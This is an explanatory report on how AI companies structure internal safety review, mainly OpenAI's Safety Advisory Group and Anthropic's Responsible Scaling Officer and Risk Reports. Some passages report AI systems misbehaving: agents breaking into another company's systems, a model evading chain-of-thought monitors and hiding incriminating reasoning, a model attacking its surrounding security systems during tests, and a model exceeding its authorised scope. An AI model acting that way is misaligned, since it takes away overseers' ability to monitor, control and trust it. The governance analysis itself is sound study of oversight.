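# How AI developers organise internal safety review groups

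## What a safety review group does and the choices in setting one up

A safety review group examines evidence that an AI company's models could be dangerous and recommends, or sometimes decides, what the company should do about it. Developers of the most capable models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Test scores are rarely enough to decide whether to release a model. Someone also has to judge whether the test measured the right thing, how likely harm is and which precautions would be enough. The people who ran the test and the people who want to sell the model may not be the best judges, so this job usually goes to a small internal group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

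The group usually refers to the company's safety framework, a published policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. Frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these policies as making if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take a stated step if a model reaches the threshold. It can be hard to establish whether a model has reached one. In 2025, several developers either reported early-warning alerts for new models or said they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been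 crossed.

### One finding, from the test to the board

In a hypothetical case, a tester with a background in virology works for a developer that plans to release a new model in four weeks. She poses as a novice with bad intentions and asks the model about a laboratory task that stands in the way of producing a dangerous pathogen. The model works out why an attempt failed and suggests a correction that she thinks would work. This is a safety finding, which is a result, observation or report suggesting that a model, a safeguard or a use of the model could cause harm. That evening she writes a report that gives the model version, her questions, the answers, and the fact that she used a copy without the safeguards that the public version will have. Testing without safeguards first is normal, since frameworks commonly call for an initial measurement of capabilities before safeguards are added.

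The report goes to the review group, whose members have to decide how worried to be. They consider whether a real novice would have understood the answer and whether he could have found it with a search engine. Published research does not give them a simple answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in a physical laboratory, found that the average advantage per task was probably modest, and its statistical estimates exclude anything above 2.6-fold. Laboratory work seems to be a bigger obstacle than the computer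 tasks suggest, though a trial of mid-2025 models is limited evidence about newer ones.

The group may also decide that the tester imagined the wrong user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this literature, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can check the answers. The tester's verdict on the correction also needs checking, because one expert's opinion that an answer "would work" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The same review cites a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting on which virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1 per cent, while the leading model scored 43.8 per cent.

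So the group asks for a second virologist's opinion and for a repeat of the test with the safeguards in place. In the repeat, a filter blocks most, but not all, of the dangerous answers. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk.

The group then has to present its view in a form that an executive can use, such as a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define this as a structured and evidenced argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. They sketch an internal process in which a designated team writes the case, an internal review team evaluates it and the company's leadership decides. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worry about the last step because the executives who decide may have limited technical background. They also show how quickly confidence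 falls over a long argument, using a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, a reader had to be about 99.3 per cent sure of every component, because 0.993 to the power of seven is roughly 0.95. If the reader is only 95 per cent sure of each, and the components are independent, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70 per cent. A chief executive who hears that the experts are "fairly confident" at every step may not notice how much lower confidence in the conclusion should be.

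In the invented case, the group recommends delaying the release by two weeks to strengthen the filter. The recommendation goes to the decision-maker, the person or body that can approve, delay or stop training, internal use or release. Here that is the chief executive, who orders the stronger filter but keeps the release date. She can do so because the group has only advisory authority, meaning it can recommend but not block. But the company's rules require the head of the group to inform the board whenever an executive departs from the group's advice, so the directors receive the finding, the recommendation and the chief executive's reasons. Each of these steps is an escalation, in which someone passes a finding to a person with more authority, inside or outside the company, under a stated trigger or deadline. In some places, the law may also require escalation to a public authority.

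### The group and its neighbours

The review group weighs the evidence that testers produce. Buhl and colleagues want different parts of a company to create, review and stress-test a safety case. Without that separation, the tester in the example would be grading her own work. However, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they count on a later body to catch mistakes.

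Incident response is different from safety review, although the same people may take part in both. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the industry association Frontier Model Forum (2026) defines it as containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time, mainly through the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams. In the invented case, nothing has happened outside a test, so there is nothing to contain. If an employee had found the same exchange in a customer's chat log a week after release, the response team would have had to act within hours. The review group would then have considered whether the model should stay available.

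The board of directors is less directly involved. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns it to oversee senior management's decisions about risk, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists a board committee that oversees all such decisions among its grading criteria. Directors need to know that a disagreement exists and how the chief executive resolved it, but they would not normally read the tester's transcript. Internal audit, a team independent of management that checks whether risk controls work, also reports directly to the board, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains.

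### Five choices

A company setting up a safety review group has to decide the group's size and membership, what authority it has, who else may see its material, when a finding must be escalated and how quickly, and how to restrict dangerous or confidential details. Much of the guidance comes from Schuett and colleagues, who wrote about ethics boards, which are similar but have a broader remit. Most of the questions they raise also apply to safety review groups.

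The boards they listed had between 7 and 22 members. A large board can take more cases and draw on more kinds of knowledge. Members of a small board can talk and agree more easily, but one member with a conflict of interest has more influence. Seniority matters most where the group can only advise, because senior people can more easily get information and be heard. The hours members work matter at least as much as the number of members. Schuett and colleagues describe a range from full-time work down to an hour or two a week, and an hour or two seems too little time to assess the virology report properly.

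The choice that attracts most attention is how much authority to give the group. In the invented example, a group with blocking authority could have held the release until the filter improved. Schuett and colleagues expect boards with legally binding powers to be more effective, but they also expect many companies to refuse to create them. They think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to give a body inside the company legally binding powers. An internal group's veto is therefore a company rule, and the people it restrains may be able to change the rule or disband the group. Advisory bodies still have some power because their members can resign in public. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did so in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Buhl and colleagues suggest starting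 with a provisional body that gives advice and takes on decisions once it has built up capacity.

A company also has to decide who outside the group may see the material it reviews. Under a need-to-know rule, people see sensitive material only if their task requires it. Alternatively, the company can let safety researchers, or all staff, read the reports and comment. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways an information channel can fail. Recipients can get too many reports without context or priority, or a report can fail to reach the person who most needs it because nobody has the job of receiving it. The Forum was describing exchanges between organisations, but both failures can also happen within a single company.

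A trigger for escalation can be a capability threshold or something earlier and easier to measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* uses the term "key risk indicators" for measurable signals that stand in for a risk, such as a model's performance on a specific task. A company might require testers to notify the review group whenever a score passes a set level, whatever they think of the result. That rule would have missed the tester's discovery, which came from a conversation, so a company also needs some trigger that rests on judgement. The Forum warns that deadlines for reporting to authorities lead to premature and unreliable reports if they assume a finished analysis. Requiring a short notice within a day and a full assessment later would avoid some of that. The group must also be able to meet at short notice. Schuett and colleagues observe that a board which cannot call its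 own extra meetings will handle emergencies badly, and that requiring too high a quorum or majority makes it more likely to do nothing.

The last choice concerns the contents of the documents. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it, such as the model's correction to the laboratory procedure. Other details are merely confidential, such as the existence of an unreleased model or the name of an employee who complained. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts the results of biological safety tests into those companies should make public, those they should share only with trusted experts and those they should keep private. The Forum made the tiers deliberately cautious, so information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence about the effects. A company can sort information for its own staff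 in the same way, but it then has to decide who does the sorting.

### Independence against expertise, and sharing against leaks

The people who know most about a finding are usually those who built the model or ran the test, and they have reasons to favour one interpretation. Barrett and colleagues describe this as goal-oriented reasoning. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe can start to favour evidence that supports that conclusion, even without being dishonest. It may pick a test task so hard that the model fails, and treat the failure as proof that the model lacks the ability being tested.

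More independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, have less stake in the result, but Buhl and colleagues point out that they may also have less time and less hands-on expertise with the models than an internal safety team. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an idea of how limited an outside review can be. Six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The company clarified one claim before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no access to any underlying hazard analysis and could not tell whether the company had used the argument in its release decision.

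They still found serious gaps. The argument relied on the assumption that an AI would need great skill at concealment to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any concealment. Raising that objection required someone new to the argument, but not privileged access. Judging whether a filter works on an unreleased model does require access, and the invented developer has four weeks for this, not three months.

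Barrett and colleagues propose that the team attack its own argument first, followed by experts elsewhere in the company who did not help to build it, and then by outsiders. An internal review group fits most naturally at the second stage. It can reach documents and people that outsiders cannot, but its members work for the company whose release they may want to delay, and Schuett and colleagues note that internal members have less protection from reprisals. An embedded evaluator addresses the same problem by giving an outside assessor lasting, employee-like access to a developer.

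Deciding who can read the tester's report is a separate difficulty. The report would benefit from more readers, such as another virologist, the engineer who built the filter, and a security specialist who knows how people get around filters. But it contains a plausible correction to a dangerous procedure, and each added reader could forward the file or lose a laptop. Restricting access also makes errors last longer, because fewer people can catch them. Outsiders tend to be excluded first, so a company that tightens access to prevent leaks may lose some of its most independent readers.

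A company can split the report, sharing the conclusion widely but restricting the procedure to a few specialists. This works as long as the specialists agree. If the two virologists disagree about whether the correction would succeed, the other members will have to decide whose judgement to trust without having seen the details in dispute.

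## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee

OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor, and the board reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. This brought a second company into the review, though not a disinterested one, because Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its own products.

Later in 2023, in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a team named Preparedness, which would research and monitor catastrophic risks. That December, OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and tied limits on development and release to a model's level of risk. Roughly speaking, the Preparedness team would produce the evidence and SAG would judge it. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing SAG as a "cross-functional" group, with members from different parts of the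 company, that makes recommendations to leadership.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, contains the detailed rules. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

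### From test results to a recommendation

The process applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to changes that make earlier safety reports out of date. It also applies to some systems that only employees will use, if those systems can carry out tasks on their own and are substantially more capable than earlier ones. SAG decides whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear. Well before it receives any test results, SAG also approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm and are the basis for the thresholds.

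Staff first run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything important for interpreting them.

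SAG can respond to the Capabilities Report in three ways:

- It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend that staff put the matching safeguards in place and assess them.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one, if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an outside evaluation or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

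SAG weighs all the evidence, including how sound the test was, so a high score alone does not settle the question. In the invented case, the virologist's discovery produced no score, so it would reach SAG only if someone thought to include it among the noteworthy observations.

If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and matches each to the safeguards meant to prevent it. It also covers how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains and any notable gaps in the information. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which take harmful actions nobody asked for. To show that malicious users pose little risk, for example, staff might argue that the model reliably refuses them, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trusted people have access.

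SAG then has three possible recommendations:

- It can recommend release, if it is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
- It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
- It can find them inadequate and propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.

SAG's listed options do not include a flat refusal, although demanding safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build would have the same effect. OpenAI also wants SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That may help the group stay on good terms with product teams, but it means reviewers are expected to consider the disadvantages of delay, which the people who want to release the model will already be pointing out.

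SAG also considers what other companies' models already make possible. If OpenAI can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own requirements. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. SAG therefore judges how much risk a release would add when similar models may already exist, which is harder than judging whether the model is dangerous.

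### Who appoints the group and who can read its advice

SAG can only advise. Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI adds that leadership can also make decisions without SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents SAG from delaying a release by not finishing its review.

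Leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew for continuity. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. If a risk develops rapidly, staff can request a fast track, under which SAG handles the report urgently and the chair works with leadership on the immediate response. OpenAI gives no specific deadline for this.

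It also gives no group size, quorum or voting rule. An outsider cannot tell whether SAG falls within the range of 7 to 22 members that Schuett and colleagues found among ethics boards. Because the chair can settle disagreements, the group's size matters less than it would on a board that votes, and the choice of chair matters more. OpenAI describes the members as company leaders, which suggests they have other jobs, but does not say how much time they spend on SAG.

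OpenAI documents the reports that SAG receives, along with SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, with limits for "highly sensitive information". The framework does not define that phrase or specify who applies it. The rule is more open than strict need-to-know, since employees do not have to show that they need the summary for their work. But they have to know that there is something to ask for, and a summary may leave out details that a specialist would need to spot a mistake.

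The rule could still make it harder to overrule SAG quietly. An employee who reads that the group wanted stronger safeguards, and then sees the release go ahead without them, can tell that leadership overruled it. Employees who suspect a violation of the framework can raise a concern through OpenAI's internal policy, but rejecting SAG's advice is not a violation, so the concern might go no further.

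### The Safety and Security Committee

The board oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who thus helped oversee decisions he was responsible for. One of the committee's first tasks was a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become an independent board oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee.

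Under the 2025 framework, the committee can see how the process works, review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary", but OpenAI does not explain what would make a reversal necessary. Appendix B also has no rule, like the one in the invented case, requiring someone to tell the directors whenever the chief executive departs from the review group's advice.

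OpenAI published a second document in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's own board of directors oversees risk for the purposes of the code. The document refers readers back to Appendix B for the details of release decisions, so the chief executive still makes those decisions on SAG's advice.

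The governance framework covers some risks that the Preparedness Framework does not. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, in a single incident, whereas the death threshold in the Preparedness Framework is in the thousands. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, while OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI could therefore be legally required to assess a risk that falls outside SAG's main set of rules.

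The governance framework also requires a written justification for accepting residual risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop being valid. Recommendations from SAG and external experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". That phrase may apply only to the external experts. If it also applies to SAG, it is weaker than the 2025 rule, under which SAG reviews every covered release.

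SAG is one of several bodies and officials that may propose changes to this document, and OpenAI's legal department manages the process. Important changes go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI has promised to publish these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

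### The dispute over the Preparedness team

SAG depends on other people for the evidence it reviews. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article on 18 August.

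In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those staff still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The May 2026 governance framework had listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it, but the spokesperson named no successor in the statement that TNW printed.

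TNW's main concern is that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. It also gives the counterargument that specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models and less likely to file warnings that nobody acts on. Both points seem right, but some risks span several subjects. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. A cybersecurity specialist might not think to report the model's ability to work without direction. If nobody below SAG combines the findings, SAG has to do it, so its members' range of expertise matters more.

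### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

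"Cannot rule out" is closest to asking for a deep dive while taking precautions in case the model is Critical, though it is not one of the three findings SAG can make on a Capabilities Report. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it could act as an agent. This seems better than waiting for a firm finding, because a Critical model could do damage inside the company during testing.

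OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

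In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In one set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The company also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to follow this with a programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate security work. The release began two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations had access first, and paying customers were to follow within days.

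OpenAI monitors Astra partly by checking its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's main reassurance was that Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave. In tests where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

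A review group should discuss how much reassurance to take from a result of zero. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Outsiders can read the evidence on both sides, but they cannot see how SAG assessed it.

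OpenAI did not mention SAG or the board in any of the four posts it published about these decisions between 7 August and 3 September. The table compares the steps in the framework with what the posts made public.

| Step in the 2025 framework | What the posts disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Selected test results and expert assessments | The report that went to SAG |
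| SAG's finding on capability | The company's conclusions of 7 August and 1 September | Whether SAG agreed, and whether it used the fast track |
| Safeguards Report | The main safeguards, some test results and known weaknesses | SAG's view of the residual risk |
| SAG's recommendation | Nothing | Whether SAG proposed the limits on access |
| Leadership's decision | The release and its conditions | Who made the decision, and whether it followed SAG's advice |
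| Board oversight | Nothing | Whether the committee reviewed the decision |

This does not necessarily breach the framework, because OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for a release, but not SAG's recommendation. Without the recommendation, though, outsiders can infer little about SAG's influence from the restricted release. It looks like something SAG might have proposed, but executives could have reached the same result on their own.

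OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was shelving the model's public release, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, later confirmed the decision in general terms, citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when more time is needed to meet the company's safety standards. It remains unclear whether SAG recommended the delay or leadership acted first.

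### Whether the board can make up for leadership's choice of reviewers

The obvious criticism of this structure is that the chief executive appoints the people who review the chief executive's decisions. Leadership also decides each year which members stay and picks the chair, who settles disagreements. SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework, but under the usual process leadership makes the final decision, including on SAG's own rules. Even without being threatened, a member who has recommended two unpopular delays and wants another term may hesitate to recommend a third.

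The main reply, which has some force, is that the board can overrule leadership. The committee has been independent since September 2024, and a chief executive has reason to take SAG's advice seriously if he may have to explain to the committee why he rejected it. There is also a practical case for letting leadership choose SAG's members. Schuett and colleagues point to the value of seniority in advisory groups, and a chief executive is well placed to appoint senior people and more likely to listen to reviewers he respects.

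However, the directors can correct only the problems they know about. Under Appendix B, the committee gets its reports and information from leadership, and SAG has no stated right to approach the directors directly. If SAG's members disagree and the chair decides for them, the directors may receive a single recommendation with no sign of the dispute. The problem is worse if leadership has appointed reviewers who rarely object, because SAG would recommend release, leadership would accept, and the directors would see no conflict to investigate.

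OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence against the most cynical view. It delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted the model's most dangerous functions and held back its successor, all of which probably cost it money. But it made these decisions soon after a serious public incident, when the executives had their own reasons to be careful. They do not show what SAG would do without a recent incident and under pressure to match a competitor's release.

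The criticism therefore holds only in part. The board is a check on a chief executive who rejects good advice, but a much weaker one on a chief executive who appoints people unlikely to give it. Giving the committee a vote on SAG's membership would address this weakness. OpenAI could also let any SAG member who disagrees with a recommendation go to the committee without going through leadership.

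### The rewritten framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would change its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised a broader approach that would combine its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023.

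There is no sign that OpenAI had published the new version by mid-November. It was still using the existing levels on 5 November, when it gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that helps security researchers look for flaws and test how attackers could use them. OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

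The delay matters because OpenAI said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text sets out security controls and example safeguards only for High. OpenAI could argue that the requirements it introduced for Astra in August supplied the missing standard, but if so, it wrote that standard while still working on the model. Some work on Astra continued throughout, under stricter controls, and OpenAI released the model 27 days after first raising the alarm.

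Changes OpenAI has already made give some idea of what a new version might contain. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use and again before external release. Under a new emergency rule, automated monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This lets staff on call stop a training run, at least briefly, a power SAG does not have over releases.

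SAG's place in the new process is less certain. In the November post, OpenAI writes that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed with" SAG and overseen by the board committee, whereas the 2025 framework makes SAG responsible for reviewing every covered release. The softer wording may reflect the larger number of decisions, since OpenAI now reviews models at stages that the earlier process often did not reach, and a small group could not examine them all. But if "may" also applies to releases, SAG would no longer be guaranteed a part in the decisions it was set up to review.

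## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and internal risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, much of the work that OpenAI gives to its Safety Advisory Group. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, approve decisions about models together. They rely on Risk Reports, which are long assessments of how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe and how likely that is.

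Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains the rules for its Responsible Scaling Officer and internal risk reports. Anthropic has had such a framework since September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits it with publishing the first of this kind. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect.

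### One officer in place of a committee

The post of Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version of the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity.

The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, makes sure it has enough resources, and handles reports that someone has broken it.

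A single officer needs no quorum and cannot blame other committee members for a bad decision. But nobody is an expert in virology, computer security and machine learning, so the officer depends heavily on whoever explains the evidence. The officer's duties are also an awkward combination, since the same person approves decisions and interprets the rules they must satisfy. A chief executive will probably listen more readily to a co-founder than to a junior employee, though a co-founder also has more to gain from the company's success.

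Risk Reports need approval from both the chief executive and the officer, which on a literal reading gives the officer a veto, more power than the Safety Advisory Group has. However, the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the veto is much weaker.

### From draft to decision

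Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all the models available to the public, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically. The reports address at least four dangers:

- help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons
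- help for well-resourced teams that want to develop new ones
- sabotage by a misaligned model that people rely on in a high-stakes setting
- automation of research, especially research on AI itself

Anthropic's subject experts assess these risks and draft the report. They must estimate the residual risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

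The draft report and the internal comments on it go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they must promptly send it, their decisions and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is meant to represent interests other than those of investors. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, its trustees had no financial stake in the company and could elect some of the directors, a share due to grow to a majority. Under the policy, the trustees receive regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trustees. Since Anthropic issued version 3.2 in April 2026, the trustees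 have also been able to ask for an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

The directors and trustees normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if a major part of Anthropic's case for releasing a dangerous model is that it adds little risk because rivals' models are already just as dangerous. OpenAI also allows itself to consider rivals' models, but it does not require its directors to approve such decisions.

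Risk Reports follow a separate schedule from model releases. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, for example in its system card. If it uses a significantly riskier model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The next Risk Report must then review how the company decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still seems reasonable. People inside the company can therefore be using a model before the public, or most of the reviewers, see the case for it.

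In the invented case from the first section, the virologist's discovery would probably go into the analysis of the new model, and the officer would have to approve the release. The chief executive could not keep the original date just by rejecting advice, as she did in that case. But four weeks is much shorter than the interval between Risk Reports, and the policy does not describe, step by step, how the officer should approve a single model between reports.

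### Ways for staff to object

Sending the internal comments to the board avoids a weakness in OpenAI's arrangement, where a disagreement may never reach the directors. An Anthropic employee who thinks an assessment is wrong can object in writing, and the directors should receive the objection even if the chief executive and the officer reject it. The authors may also revise the report in response to comments, so a good objection could change the assessment.

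Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to find faults in these arguments. The company tried this arrangement in 2025 with a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It finished the main draft on 20 August and sent it to the team and to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses risks from AI models. Anthropic says it let both groups read the text withheld from the public and asked them whether withholding it was right.

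Anthropic published the reviews alongside the report. The authors largely agreed with them and made some changes, but did not accept every concern. They thought more discussion would have settled some of the disagreements, but published anyway because the subject was urgent. This seems a sensible way to handle a dispute among experts, because readers could compare the arguments for themselves and neither side could delay publication by refusing to agree.

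The practice continued in 2026, at least in part. Anthropic said at the time that the Stress-Testing Team had received the redacted text of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February. But the current policy does not mention the team. It requires comprehensive internal feedback, but does not require Anthropic to assign anyone to argue the other side or to publish those arguments. Open requests for comment can easily produce many small corrections from busy people and no sustained criticism of the main argument. A team with time set aside for that criticism is a better safeguard, and would be better still if the policy required Anthropic to have one.

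An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can complain anonymously through a separate route. Staff must be able to choose who receives the complaint, and the choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who complained from retaliation.

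The board receives a quarterly update on all internal complaints about possible violations, including unfounded ones. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. In March 2026 Anthropic published revised internal rules on these complaints, which added an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. This helps an employee who notices something odd but doesn't know whether it breaks a rule, and who may not want to accuse anyone.

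Like OpenAI's, the complaints process does not cover cases where the experts followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion, because they have not breached the policy. An employee who disagrees with them has to rely on the comments that go to the board, or speak publicly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, although these employees would presumably still have to protect confidential information.

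### Redactions and who reads the full text

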